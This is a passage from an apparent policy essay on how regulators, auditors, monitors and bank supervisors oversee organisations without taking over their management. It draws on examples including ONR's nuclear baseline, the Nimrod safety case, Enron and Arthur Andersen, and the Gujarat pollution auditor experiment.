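The operator starts with a claim that could turn out to be false, for example that a gas fire will not stop the crew from reaching a protected refuge and surviving there until rescue. The operator then divides the claim into parts: detectors will find the gas, valves will cut off the supply, a wall will hold back the fire for two hours, and rescuers will arrive within that time. Each part needs its own evidence, such as fire tests on the wall, maintenance records for the valves and timed drills with a full crew. If rescue takes three hours in bad weather, the argument fails even if all the equipment works.

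The regulator's specialists then question the weak points and accept or refuse the safety case. Later, inspectors visit the platform to check whether people work as the case describes. They may find that the crew tests the valves once a year, although the operator's argument depends on monthly tests.

The operator still decides on the platform's layout, equipment, crew and maintenance, including whether to build a stronger wall or move the refuge further from the gas. But a regulator that refuses a safety case until the wall is stronger has influenced the design. Other operators will hear about the refusal and strengthen their own walls before submitting their cases. The regulator therefore partly shapes the designs it accepts, although the operator remains responsible for them. Accepting cases also creates a mild self-review threat, because an inspector who finds a serious flaw in an accepted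 case has to report that colleagues missed it.

### The nuclear baseline

British nuclear sites also need safety cases. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) attaches 36 standard conditions to each site licence, and condition 14 defines a safety case as "documentation to justify safety" from design to decommissioning, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing*. The government has accepted a review's proposals, which will change who grants these licences and how.

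Condition 36 applies similar reasoning to staff. The licensee must provide and maintain "adequate financial and human resources" for safe operation, but the condition sets no number. The licensee itself lists the posts and skills it needs for nuclear safety and gives its reasons. ONR's *Function and content of the Nuclear Baseline* (2025) describes this list, called the nuclear baseline, as an expression of the "people safety case".

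ONR expects a company to include in its baseline every role that could affect nuclear safety, however junior. The company must explain each staffing level and cannot simply cite its current headcount. One person may hold several roles only if they have enough time for all of them, and nobody should both carry out an activity and oversee it. When staff numbers fall below the baseline, the company needs measures to cover the gap and a credible plan to close it. It may recruit, move staff, use contractors, or reduce or delay the work.

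The AI company in the earlier invented case had 12 posts for reviewing alerts. Under a condition like this one, the company would have chosen and justified that number itself. The overseer would then have held the company to it, and could also have challenged the reasoning behind it.

In its inspection guide, *LC 36*, ONR tells inspectors to interview directors, managers and ordinary workers, and to check that people in post can realistically do their jobs. Warning signs include persistent staff shortages, late maintenance, and people who hold posts for long periods without the required qualifications. Inspectors who find these signs should check whether they have another explanation, such as a lack of qualified candidates.

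ONR's inspectors therefore routinely examine organisational structure, which the NRC left to management in 2004. ONR reduces the risk of taking over management's job by making the company propose and defend the structure.

### Cutting a safety team from 20 to 14

Condition 36 also covers reorganisations. The company must classify each change by its significance for safety and document why the change is safe. ONR's *Organisational change* (2024) gives inspectors four illustrative categories.

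| Category | Possible harm to safety if the change goes badly | Example | ONR's involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Major, with possible effects beyond the site | Sale of the company | The company waits for ONR's formal agreement |
| 2 | Significant, for much or all of the site | Significant cut to a team with a safety role | ONR gets at least 20 working days' notice and may review the change first |
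| 3 | Minor, for one plant or department | Small cut to a team | ONR samples the company's register and may review the change first |
| 4 | Negligible or none | Staff leave after finishing a project | As for category 3 |

Suppose 20 people at a nuclear site check whether proposed changes to the plant are safe, and the company wants to cut the team to 14. This cut belongs in category 2. ONR gives no percentage for a "significant" cut, but the company would struggle to describe losing 30 percent of the team as small, and ONR expects it to choose the higher category in borderline cases. The company cannot split the cut into three proposals of two posts each, which ONR calls "salami slicing". It also cannot lower the category by promising new software, because the classification must ignore any planned mitigation.

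The company next has to show that 14 people can do the work. Suppose each has 150 days a year for safety checks after leave, training and other duties. The team's capacity would fall from 3,000 days to 2,100, so the company has to explain how it would manage without the other 900. Closing a building will soon remove 500 days of checks, and the software might save another 200. Contractors could take on the last 200, but the company would need employees who understood the work well enough to supervise them. It might conclude that it needs 15 or 16 people, or that it should wait until the building has closed.

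The company would also need an implementation plan with early indicators of trouble, such as overtime and backlogs. It might go down to 17 people first and check the backlog before going further. Cutting in stages is not salami slicing, provided the company assesses the whole cut at the start.

If ONR decides to review the proposal, the company must wait for its agreement. ONR might object that nobody has tried the software on real checks. The company could then run a trial, keep more people or abandon the cut. ONR notes that this power to withhold agreement has no formal legal basis, because it comes from arrangements that the company and the regulator have agreed. But condition 36 gives ONR a legal power to halt a reorganisation, which it expects to use rarely.

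A halt belongs at step 6 on the scale of intervention, but here it is unusually close to step 7. While the reorganisation is halted, the company has to keep its 20 people, so ONR has in effect fixed the headcount, although the company chose and justified that number itself.

ONR also influences organisations before they propose anything. It belongs to the working group behind the industry's own guide, the Nuclear Industry Safety Directors Forum's *Nuclear Baseline and the Management of Organisational Change* (2025), and it tells inspectors that arrangements consistent with the guide are sufficient for compliance. In *LC36 Organisational Capability*, ONR concluded that NNB GenCo, the company behind the Hinkley Point C power station, had the essential elements of adequate arrangements. It said that three years of dialogue had improved the company's approach. The dialogue was probably useful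 to NNB GenCo, but ONR must now inspect arrangements that it helped to shape.

### When requiring a plan is enough

Condition 36 is an example of what Coglianese and Lazer (2003) call management-based regulation. The regulator requires a firm to analyse its own risks and plan how to control them, rather than specifying the equipment or methods the firm must use or the results it must achieve. The firm largely decides what the plan contains.

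They expect this to work best when firms differ too much for a single technical rule and when results are hard to measure. Their examples are food safety, chemical accidents and pollution, but nuclear sites and oil platforms also fit fairly well, because no two are quite alike and major accidents are too rare for a regulator to judge a site by counting them.

A firm that knows its own risks will not necessarily plan well. Let *C* be the cost of planning and *M* the firm's gain or loss from carrying out the plan. The firm learns *M* only after it has planned, so it first compares *C* with the expected value of *M*, *E(M)*. This gives four cases.

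| Is planning worth the cost to the firm? | Does carrying out the plan pay? | What the regulator must enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, *E(M)* > *C* | Yes, *M* > 0 | Nothing |
| No, *E(M)* < *C* | Yes, *M* > 0 | Planning |
| Yes, *E(M)* > *C* | No, *M* < 0 | Carrying out the plan |
| No, *E(M)* < *C* | No, *M* < 0 | Both |

Coglianese and Lazer think the last case is probably the most common. They also show how enforcement can discourage a firm from looking for problems. If planning has a 10 percent chance of revealing a saving of $1 million, its expected value is $100,000, and the firm will plan if planning costs less than that. But if there is also a 10 percent chance that planning will reveal a measure that helps only the public, and the regulator will force the firm to adopt it at a cost of $2 million, the expected value falls to minus $100,000 and the firm has a reason not to plan. Similarly,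 a manager who wants to cut a safety team may avoid commissioning a workload study, which is a good reason to make the study compulsory.

The early results were mixed. Massachusetts required firms to plan how to use fewer toxic chemicals, but not to carry out their plans. In one survey, about 80 percent of facilities reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified, though that could mean only a few. Food regulators had more trouble. Three years after American fish processors had to start writing safety plans, most still had plans that broke the rules. The US Department of Agriculture had inspectors in every meat plant, but they lacked the expertise to judge a plant's plan and could check only whether the plant followed it. Officials in the department's two largest inspection offices expected to need up to five more years to review all the plans.

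Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, doubt that such strategies are reliable enough to be the main means of environmental protection. ONR oversees far fewer sites than a food regulator and can examine each more closely, but it still needs inspectors who can recognise a weak plan even when it is well written.

### The Nimrod safety case

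On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe, a danger created by design changes decades earlier. The aircraft had a safety case, but it missed the danger.

According to *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), BAE Systems drew up the Nimrod aircraft's safety case with a Ministry of Defence project team, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the review, called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" (quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance*, London Review of Books). The people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years.

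In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) added that the air and ground crews had no part in writing the Nimrod safety case and that few of them knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a slide presentation, although 40 percent of the risks, including the fatal one, had not been properly dealt with. He found similar faults in military safety cases generally. Consultants, some of whom had never seen the aircraft, set out to show that it was safe instead of asking how it might fail, and they produced long documents that gave minor hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones.

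The Nimrod case is weaker evidence against safety cases in industries with an independent regulator, because the armed forces had no single airworthiness regulator until 2010, when the Military Aviation Authority, which Haddon-Cave had recommended, began work. But the railways had similar problems. At Lord Cullen's later inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove train crash, a former railway inspector said that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether an accepted safety case was itself adequate.

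Haddon-Cave wanted the armed forces to keep safety cases but to make them much shorter, write them in-house and give front-line staff a major role. He also wanted to rename them "Risk Cases", so that nobody would start by assuming that a system was safe. The government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, but the new name was among the four it rejected, according to UK MAA's *5 years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014).

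He also recommended that the regulator own the risk case for each type of aircraft, and that the regulator or the armed services draw it up. This would prevent the work from being outsourced to a manufacturer with an interest in the result. The proposal fits badly with the separation of assessment from management, because a regulator that owns a risk case is badly placed to judge it. The operator also has less reason to treat the case as its own.

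Haddon-Cave also defended safety cases, telling the nuclear engineers that they were "invaluable". He recommended an article by Tim Kelly, a safety engineer at the University of York, who attributes bad safety cases to avoidable mistakes. Kelly thinks the biggest mistake is aiming to produce a document rather than a convincing argument. He adds that a good case needs someone who can challenge its assumptions as well as someone who can write it. Kelly and his colleague John McDermid thought operators should argue that risks are under control, and say where they are not, because no system is absolutely safe.

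This is a good answer to the Nimrod failures, most of which a competent and curious team could have avoided. But it makes the method hard to test, since its defenders can blame every failure on bad practice. A company that needs the regulator's acceptance to operate also still has an incentive to write a reassuring document.

A staffing baseline can go wrong in the same way if the company matches 20 names to 20 posts without checking whether the work gets done. ONR warns that a company is unlikely to assess many changes adequately without consulting the affected staff, who know best what their work involves. In the safety team example, the people who do the checks could tell an inspector about a backlog that managers had left out of the proposal.

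## Rules that keep auditors and corporate monitors out of management, 2000 to 2026

Financial auditors have the most explicit rules of any overseers against managing the organisations they assess. An auditor examines a company's accounts and tells the shareholders whether they give a fair picture. The company pays for this work, so the auditor has a reason to please it. For decades the large accounting firms also sold consulting services to the companies they audited.

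In 2000, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates public companies, tightened its rules on auditor independence. Its *Revision of the Commission's Auditor Independence Requirements* covered auditors' investments in their clients, their relatives' jobs and the services they could sell. Audit firms had lobbied hard against a broad ban on consulting, and they kept much of that business. An auditor could still take over part of a client's internal audit, the work of checking the company's own controls.

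### Enron and Arthur Andersen

The energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. It had kept debts and losses out of its accounts through partnerships run by its own finance staff. In 2000, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for other work. A special committee of Enron's board later found that Andersen had billed $5.7 million for advice on transactions with these partnerships.

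Andersen then audited the accounts that contained the results of those transactions. To object, Andersen would have had to say that its own advice, which Enron had paid for, was wrong. This is a clear example of the self-review threat. ICAEW's *Code of Ethics 2026* (2026) defines the threat to include earlier judgements by other people in the same firm, so an accounting firm does not remove it just by giving the advice and the audit to different employees.

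Enron is less useful for showing how much damage the self-review threat does by itself, because Andersen also had the simpler motive of keeping a client that paid it $52 million a year. Andersen's chief executive told Congress that Enron had withheld information about one of the partnerships. A ban on consulting removes one reason for an auditor to overlook problems, but it does not make the client honest. The NRC had the same difficulty with the owner of Davis-Besse.

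### The ban on management functions

Enron and other corporate scandals gave the public the impression that a company's outside accountants would help executives "cook the books", as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) put it in testimony to Congress. Congress had created the PCAOB in response to the scandals, through the *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*, to register and inspect audit firms and set their standards.

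Section 201 of the Act makes it unlawful for a firm to sell certain services to a company while auditing it. The SEC's detailed rules of 2003 list these services, which include bookkeeping, the design of financial information systems, valuations, outsourced internal audit, legal services, and "management functions or human resources". The auditor may sell other services, such as tax advice, only if the client's audit committee, a group of directors who oversee the accounts, approves them in advance.

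The SEC based the rules on three principles: an auditor cannot act as management, audit its own work or serve as the client's advocate. The SEC reasoned that keeping a client's books conflicts with the first two. An accountant who finds a mistake in books kept by their own firm may hesitate to mention it, because the firm could lose the bookkeeping contract or face a lawsuit. Keeping the books is also part of management's job.

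Alles, Kogan and Vasarhelyi thought the SEC's rules were less definitive than the Act about what counts as a non-audit service. One reason may be that the rules make an exception for five services, including bookkeeping and valuations, which an auditor may provide if it is reasonable to conclude that the results will not be subject to audit procedures.

The ban on management functions has no such exception. Under Rule 2-01 of the SEC (2021), an auditor may not act, even temporarily, as a client's director, officer or employee, or perform "any decision-making, supervisory, or ongoing monitoring function" for the client. An auditor who checks each day's payments on the company's behalf becomes one of the company's own controls, and will have to assess that control at the end of the year. The NRC's resident inspectors also monitor nuclear plants every day, but they do it for the government.

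The rule against auditors acting as a client's employees can apply even when the work itself is harmless. In a 2014 report on audit staff lent to clients, the SEC stressed that it considers whether an arrangement "results in the accountant acting as management or an employee". The same question arises for evaluators who work in AI companies' offices.

The international ethics code for accountants gives a fuller list of what counts as management. ICAEW, the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales, based its 2026 code on the international edition of October 2025 and applied it from 1 July. For most British audits the country's accounting regulator has its own independence standard, which it designed to follow the same principles. In the ICAEW version, management responsibilities include:

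- setting policies and strategic direction
- hiring or dismissing employees
- directing employees' work and taking responsibility for it
- authorising transactions
- designing, implementing or maintaining internal controls
- deciding which of the auditor's or other outsiders' recommendations to implement

The ban on auditors deciding which recommendations to implement is the rule closest to the dispute over corrective action plans. An auditor may recommend a change, but someone at the company must decide whether to make it. The company has to appoint a person with suitable skill and experience to take responsibility for these decisions. That person must understand the auditor's work well enough to evaluate the results, but need not have the expertise to do it. Without that understanding, the company could approve whatever the auditor suggested, and the auditor would in practice be managing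 the company.

The code deals separately with the self-review threat that advice can create even when the company is free to reject it.

### Advice about hiring a financial controller

Under the SEC's rule, a company's auditor may interview candidates for financial controller if the company asks, and advise on their competence for the job. It may say, for example, that one candidate has never prepared accounts for a company with foreign subsidiaries. It may not search for candidates, negotiate the salary or tell the company whom to hire.

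If the auditor considers only one of the three candidates competent, the permitted advice could have the same effect as the forbidden advice, because the company knows whom to choose. But the company can still look for a fourth candidate, train one of the others or decide that the auditor is too strict. The auditor has also judged only the candidates' skills, which leaves it freer to criticise the new controller's work later.

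The SEC treats information systems similarly. An auditor may examine the controls in a new accounting system while another firm builds it, and may recommend improvements, but may not design the system. According to Zuckerman Law's *Violations of Auditor Independence Rules*, the SEC found that the accounting firm PwC had broken the rules by exercising decision-making authority over the design of software for a client's financial reporting.

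Other rules limit how close auditors and managers can become. The partner who leads an audit must hand it over after five years. An audit firm generally loses its independence if a member of the audit team takes a senior financial job at the client within a year. Friendship can also compromise independence. EY, another large accounting firm, agreed to pay $9.3 million to settle charges that two partners had become too close to their clients, one by exchanging gifts and frequently socialising with a client's chief financial officer.

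### Judging managers in an audit of internal control

Auditors may not manage the companies they audit, but they still have to judge how managers run them. At larger American public companies, they give one opinion on the accounts and another on internal control over financial reporting, the procedures meant to prevent or catch errors and fraud. The PCAOB's *AS 2201* (2007) sets the rules for this work.

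The auditor must evaluate the company's "control environment", which the Center for Audit Quality's *Guide to Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2019) describes as the tone of an organisation, including the integrity and competence of its people and the philosophy of its managers. This resembles safety culture, except that the aim is reliable accounts rather than safe operation. The auditor has to assess whether management's style promotes effective control, whether top managers have sound ethical values, and whether the board or audit committee understands and performs its oversight duties. Auditors therefore have to make judgements every year that are comparable to the evaluations of culture and managers' competence that the NRC declined in 2004 to make routinely.

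Suppose a sales director can record a large sale without anyone checking that the customer has agreed to it. Even if the auditor finds no false sales, it can report a "material weakness" if there is a reasonable possibility that a large error would go undetected. The PCAOB bases severity on what could go wrong, whether or not it already has. Fraud by a senior manager, even over a small sum, is a sign of a material weakness, because a manager who cheats on expenses may also override other controls.

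The auditor reports the weakness in writing to management and the audit committee before issuing its opinion, and can no longer conclude that the company's controls are effective. If the audit committee is failing at its job, the auditor must tell the full board in writing. Shareholders learn the auditor's conclusion from its published report.

But the company designs the remedy, not the auditor. It could require a second signature, move the job of recording sales to another department or change its software. If the new control is in place before the end of the year and has operated long enough for the auditor to test it, the auditor need not count the old weakness against the company.

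The company must also assess its own controls. Managers must confirm in writing that they have disclosed every deficiency they found, and that they did not base their conclusion on the auditor's tests, so they cannot wait for the auditor to find the problems. If they refuse to sign, or restrict the auditor's access, the auditor must withdraw or state that it cannot give an opinion.

The auditor stays at step 3 on the scale of intervention and cannot require a plan or stop the company from trading. It still has considerable influence, because investors and lenders read its opinion and a public company needs an audit. An overseer with the same powers would have much less influence if nobody read its reports.

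These auditors are allowed to report weak controls before they cause errors, but they often do not recognise or report them until afterwards. Rice and Weber (2012), in *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, studied companies that had to correct their accounts because of weak controls. Only a minority had acknowledged the weaknesses while the accounts were still wrong. The study covers only such companies, so it does not show how many errors other companies avoided by repairing a control in time.

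### Monitors appointed after misconduct

The Enron scandal also affected how prosecutors treat companies. In 2002 a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice after its staff destroyed Enron documents. The firm collapsed, and thousands of employees who had never worked on Enron lost their jobs. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005.

Prosecutors can avoid this kind of harm by agreeing to defer or drop charges if a company reforms. According to GAO (2009), the US Department of Justice made three such agreements in 2002, 41 in 2007 and 22 in 2008. Some required the company to hire and pay an independent monitor to oversee its compliance.

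The Justice Department had no general rules for choosing corporate monitors or limiting their work when, in 2007, a federal prosecutor in New Jersey chose John Ashcroft, a former attorney general, to monitor a maker of artificial joints. Ashcroft's firm expected to earn at least $28 million. Congress scheduled a hearing. The department issued its first guidance on monitors on the eve of Ashcroft's testimony, according to WilmerHale's *Department of Justice Issues Guidance Regarding the Selection and Use of Monitors* (2008).

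*Selection and Use of Monitors in Deferred Prosecution Agreements and Non-Prosecution Agreements*, issued by acting deputy attorney general Craig Morford (2008), stopped prosecutors from choosing monitors alone. A committee now considers the candidates, preferably at least three, and the deputy attorney general must approve the choice. The company must promise not to employ the monitor for at least a year after the monitorship ends, since a monitor who hopes for a job may be slow to report new misconduct.

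Under Morford's principles, a monitor is not an employee or agent of the company or the government. The company cannot ask the monitor for legal advice. The monitor assesses whether the company has an effective programme for preventing a repeat of its misconduct, and may propose changes, but the company remains responsible for designing the programme. Morford's reason, drawn from corporate law, is that a monitor does not answer to the shareholders.

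The company may decline a recommendation. If it does, the monitor, the company or both should tell the government and give the company's reasons. Prosecutors then consider both sides when they decide whether the company has kept to the agreement.

Suppose a monitor recommends that a company increase its compliance staff from 20 to 40. The company thinks better software would do more, so it hires five people and buys the software. It keeps its choice of remedy if the prosecutors find this reasonable. Otherwise, they can extend the monitorship or decide that the company has broken the agreement, which may revive the criminal charges. A cautious company will therefore hire the 20 people. The company can refuse a recommendation, but its freedom to do so depends heavily on what it expects the prosecutors to think, and a monitor who knows this can direct the company through recommendations alone.

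Morford tried to limit this influence by saying that a monitor's duties should be no broader than necessary to reduce the risk that the misconduct will recur, and should not include investigating the past. A monitor appointed because of bribery therefore has no reason to reorganise the company's factories. But this limit restricts the monitor less when the misconduct comes from the way the whole company works, and Morford includes corporate culture among the criteria for deciding how long an agreement should last.

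Under the guidance, a monitor who discovers new misconduct can normally choose whether to tell the company, the government or both. But if the misconduct endangers public health or safety, or involves senior managers, Morford favours reporting directly to the government, not to the company. A financial auditor in the same situation would usually start with the company's board.

About one in three corporate resolutions in the five years before October 2018 involved a monitor, according to a speech by the head of the Justice Department's Criminal Division, reported by JD Supra. The department has since become more reluctant to appoint them. In May 2025 the division's new head, Matthew Galeotti, issued *Memorandum on Selection of Monitors in Criminal Division Matters*. He kept Morford's guidance but told prosecutors to weigh a monitor's benefits more strictly against the cost, and to consider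 whether a regulator already oversees the company and whether its own controls are mature enough. He also capped monitors' hourly rates.

The division also reviewed its existing monitorships and ended some early, including those at the commodity trader Glencore. In the same month, the department agreed to let Boeing hire a compliance consultant instead of the independent monitor that an earlier plea deal required. The concern about cost is reasonable, because a monitor who bills by the hour has a reason to keep finding work. But a company whose controls look mature on paper may be the one that most needs them tested.

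### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Under most independence rules, the organisation being assessed still pays the assessor, which leaves a conflict of interest. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports an experiment that changed this arrangement.

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high potential for pollution had to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured the pollution and reported to the state regulator. Each factory chose its own auditor and negotiated the fee. Auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke. Independent teams sent by researchers found that 59 percent did. Many of the auditors' false readings were just below the limit.

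The experiment covered 473 factories in and around Ahmedabad and Surat, and the researchers chose about half at random for a new system, which ran in 2009 and 2010. It had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, which did not depend on the results.
3. Independent teams returned to some factories to repeat the auditors' measurements.
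4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Auditors under the new system were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard. The factories they audited also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the other factories, on a combined measure of air and water pollution. The worst polluters made the largest reductions. This makes sense if the regulator mainly punishes extreme violations, because the owners of those factories had the most to fear from an honest report.

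Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully at factories where the pool paid them than at factories that had hired them directly. They evidently knew how to measure pollution but lacked a reason to report what they found. Better training or a stricter code of ethics would probably have achieved less than changing who hired and paid them.

The researchers tested the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Random assignment without repeat measurements might have produced independent but lazy auditors, and repeat measurements alone might have been enough to make auditors report honestly for fear of being caught.

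The table compares these arrangements with those for company auditors and monitors.

| Assessor | Who chooses | Who pays | Who checks the assessor's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat auditor, old system | The factory | The factory | Almost nobody |
| Gujarat auditor, new system | Random assignment | A central pool | Independent teams, by measuring again |
| Auditor of an American public company | The company's audit committee | The company | The PCAOB, by inspecting a sample of audits |
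| Corporate monitor | The company and prosecutors | The company | Prosecutors, who read the reports |

Other industries could easily copy a central pool, for example by charging every company a levy, but random assignment is harder to copy. Gujarat had hundreds of factories and dozens of auditors who could do much the same job. In an industry with five large companies and three capable assessors, a random draw may assign an assessor to a company whose technology it does not understand, and every assessor will soon have worked for every company.

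Repeat measurement is the hardest part to transfer to judgements about organisations. Two teams with working instruments should get similar readings from the same chimney. If they disagree about the same company's managers, the disagreement alone doesn't show which team was dishonest or careless. Assessors can still record facts that others could check, such as how long safety alerts wait for review or how many qualified people are on a shift. A second team could then examine the same records and interview a different sample of staff.

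The Gujarat auditors also reported to a regulator that could close a factory. Without it, honest reports might have had little effect on pollution.

### Michael Power's objection

Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, argued in *The Audit Explosion* (1994) and *The Audit Society* (1997) that audits often do not examine the work they are supposed to assure. A modern organisation is too large for an auditor to check everything, so the auditor checks its systems of control. These systems leave documents, and the organisation learns to produce the ones auditors want. The public feels reassured, but the organisation's conduct may not have changed. The railway auditors who "chased paper trails" before the Ladbroke Grove crash fit this description.

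Power also noticed, before Enron, that a failed audit rarely makes people doubt auditing and usually leads them to demand more of it. Congress responded to the failed audit of Enron's accounts in much this way, adding an audit of the controls behind companies' accounts and creating a board to inspect the auditors. The board's inspectors largely examine the auditors' files, which puts them a step further from companies' conduct than the auditors.

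The Gujarat auditors misled the regulator even though they were supposed to measure smoke and waste water directly. Examining conduct instead of paperwork does not prevent this if the auditor depends on the factory for next year's fee. Power's objection therefore does not fully explain why audits fail. The experiment is also evidence against the more pessimistic view that outside audits are only a ritual, since better audits led factories to pollute less.

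But the success of the new system supports Power on one important point. The independent teams checked the auditors' work by going back to the factory and measuring the pollution again, rather than by reviewing the auditors' procedures or forms. The PCAOB's standard for internal control similarly lets an auditor repeat a control procedure to see whether it works, as well as inspect the documents. The auditor must also assess the integrity of top managers, which is much harder to check in this way, and this is where a company has the best chance of passing on the strength of its paperwork.

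## Bank supervisors and the governance of banks, 2008 to 2026

A bank takes deposits that customers can withdraw at any time and puts the money into loans and bonds that it cannot quickly turn back into cash. If enough depositors lose confidence at once, even a bank with sound loans can run out of money within a day or two. Governments insure most ordinary deposits to prevent such runs, so an insurance fund may pay for risks whose profits would have gone to shareholders. This gives the state a strong reason to look closely at how bankers run their banks.

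Rules apply to every bank alike, while supervision concerns the individual bank. Rules set a minimum for capital, for example, which is the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before anyone else loses anything. Two banks may both meet that minimum, but at one of them nobody dares to contradict the head of lending. A rule against that would be hard to write, so supervisors rely on examiners to notice it.

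Three federal agencies supervise banks in the United States. The Federal Reserve (the Fed) supervises the holding companies that own banks, and some banks directly. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits and supervises many smaller state banks.

Examiners work year-round at the largest banks, much as resident inspectors do at nuclear plants. They read board papers and internal audits, question managers and check samples of loans. They then rate the bank from 1 (best) to 5 on capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity (its ability to pay out cash when customers ask for it) and sensitivity to market risk. The system is called CAMELS, after the initials of these six categories. The ratings are confidential, but a poor rating for management can keep the bank's parent company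 out of new lines of business.

Examiners write up a serious problem as a "matter requiring attention". Under the OCC's manual, *PPM 5400-11* (2026), each one has five parts: concern, cause, consequence, corrective action and commitment. Suppose a bank has never tested its emergency borrowing plan (the concern) because nobody is in charge of it (the cause). The bank could be short of cash during a run (the consequence). The examiners require a test (the corrective action), and the bank commits to a date and a responsible manager (the commitment). Examiners state what the bank must do "at a minimum" but do not prescribe the method (Crowell & Moring, *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"*, 2026). A matter requiring attention is step 4 on the scale of intervention, and examiners reach it routinely, without a hearing or a public order.

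### The Segarra recordings

After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to examine why its supervisors had missed so much. His confidential 2009 report described examiners who deferred to the banks and were reluctant to disagree with their own superiors. The New York Fed then hired more specialists. One of them, a lawyer named Carmen Segarra, joined its supervisory team at the investment bank Goldman Sachs in late 2011 and lost her job seven months later. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, and in September 2014 the news organisation ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published excerpts.

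In one recording, the team discussed a deal in which Goldman, for a fee, temporarily held shares that the Spanish bank Santander needed to move off its books. The senior supervisor considered the deal "legal but shady". The team raised it only mildly with Goldman, and afterwards one member worried that pressing harder would discourage the bank from disclosing such deals. Segarra concluded that Goldman had no adequate firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest, and her superior pressed her to soften that conclusion.

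The New York Fed rejected her account and said it had fired her for poor performance. Goldman said it did have a policy. A court dismissed her lawsuit on legal grounds, without deciding whether she was right about Goldman.

Journalists chose the excerpts, which concern one team at one bank, but Beim had described the same habits earlier, after interviewing many more people. Examiners who work inside a bank depend on its staff for information and see them every day, so they have a reason to keep relations friendly. Extra specialists had evidently not removed that reason three years after the crisis had shown the harm deference could do.

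### Psychologists in Dutch boardrooms

The Dutch central bank, De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), concluded from the financial crisis that bad decisions show up too late in a bank's figures, and that it should examine how boards make decisions. Since about 2011 it has employed organisational psychologists alongside its financial examiners.

The psychologists usually start with documents such as minutes, then survey staff and interview directors. They also sit in on board meetings, where they note who speaks first and whether anyone changes their mind. Suppose every director tells them that the board welcomes disagreement, but nobody contradicts the chief executive in the meeting, and the year's minutes show no rejected proposals. The psychologists would describe this pattern to the board and explain why it could lead to a bad decision.

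The Dutch central bank (DNB) expects the board to deal with the risk but generally lets it choose how. For example, the chief executive could speak last, or the board could recruit more independent directors. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission told the Government Accountability Office in 2004 that direct involvement in culture crosses over into management. Yet DNB examines the conduct of individual directors and still leaves them several ways to respond.

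The method depends heavily on interpretation. Directors may behave better with a psychologist in the room, and a board that is silent in a meeting may have debated the matter the day before. DNB reduces these problems by comparing several kinds of evidence. However, it has published mostly examples to support the method, and these cannot show whether the banks it assessed later made better decisions than banks it did not assess.

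### Named managers in Britain

British regulators assign responsibility to individuals instead. In 2013 a parliamentary commission found that senior bankers had avoided blame for the crisis by claiming that they had not known about a problem or that a committee had made the decision. The Senior Managers Regime, in force for banks since March 2016, makes both excuses harder to use. The bank must write a statement of responsibilities for each of its most senior managers, and a map showing that every important area has a manager responsible for it. The regulators must approve each of these managers before they start work. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulators can fine or ban that manager, but they have to prove that he or she failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

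In April 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and up to 1.9 million of them lost access to their accounts. Five years later the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620 for not making sure the bank properly supervised the supplier running the migration.

A veto over appointments is close to step 7 on the scale of intervention, but the bank finds the candidates and decides what they do. The regime also makes it clearer who is responsible, whereas an overseer who starts making decisions usually blurs this. Regulators have fined few people under the regime, and the five-year wait in Abarca's case probably weakened the deterrent. The main effect may come before any fine, by prompting a manager who has just signed a statement of responsibilities to ask what the supplier is doing.

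### The limit on Wells Fargo's growth

In September 2016 the American bank Wells Fargo agreed to pay $185 million because its employees had opened perhaps two million accounts without customers' permission. Many employees could meet their sales targets only by cheating. Over five years the bank had dismissed about 5,300 people for cheating but kept the targets.

On 2 February 2018 the Fed barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets, until it had sufficiently improved its governance and controls. The bank had to write plans for a more effective board and better risk management, obtain the Fed's approval, carry them out and commission an independent review. The Fed also announced that Wells Fargo would replace four directors that year.

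The cap belongs at step 6. Wells Fargo could still decide which businesses to shrink, whom to hire and how to organise its controls. Replacing four directors was closer to step 7, although the Fed did not choose their successors. The Federal Aviation Administration later put a similar limit on Boeing's aircraft production.

A growth cap has practical advantages over a fine or a shutdown. Customers keep their bank, but the cost to shareholders rises every year as competitors expand, so they have a reason to press the board for repairs. The weakness of this cap was that the Fed alone decided when governance had "sufficiently improved". Outsiders could not check that the way they could check whether a company had reviewed its alerts within 24 hours for two weeks. The Fed did not lift the cap until 3 June 2025. Most of the correspondence is confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether the bank's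 problems took seven years to repair or the Fed kept raising its expectations.

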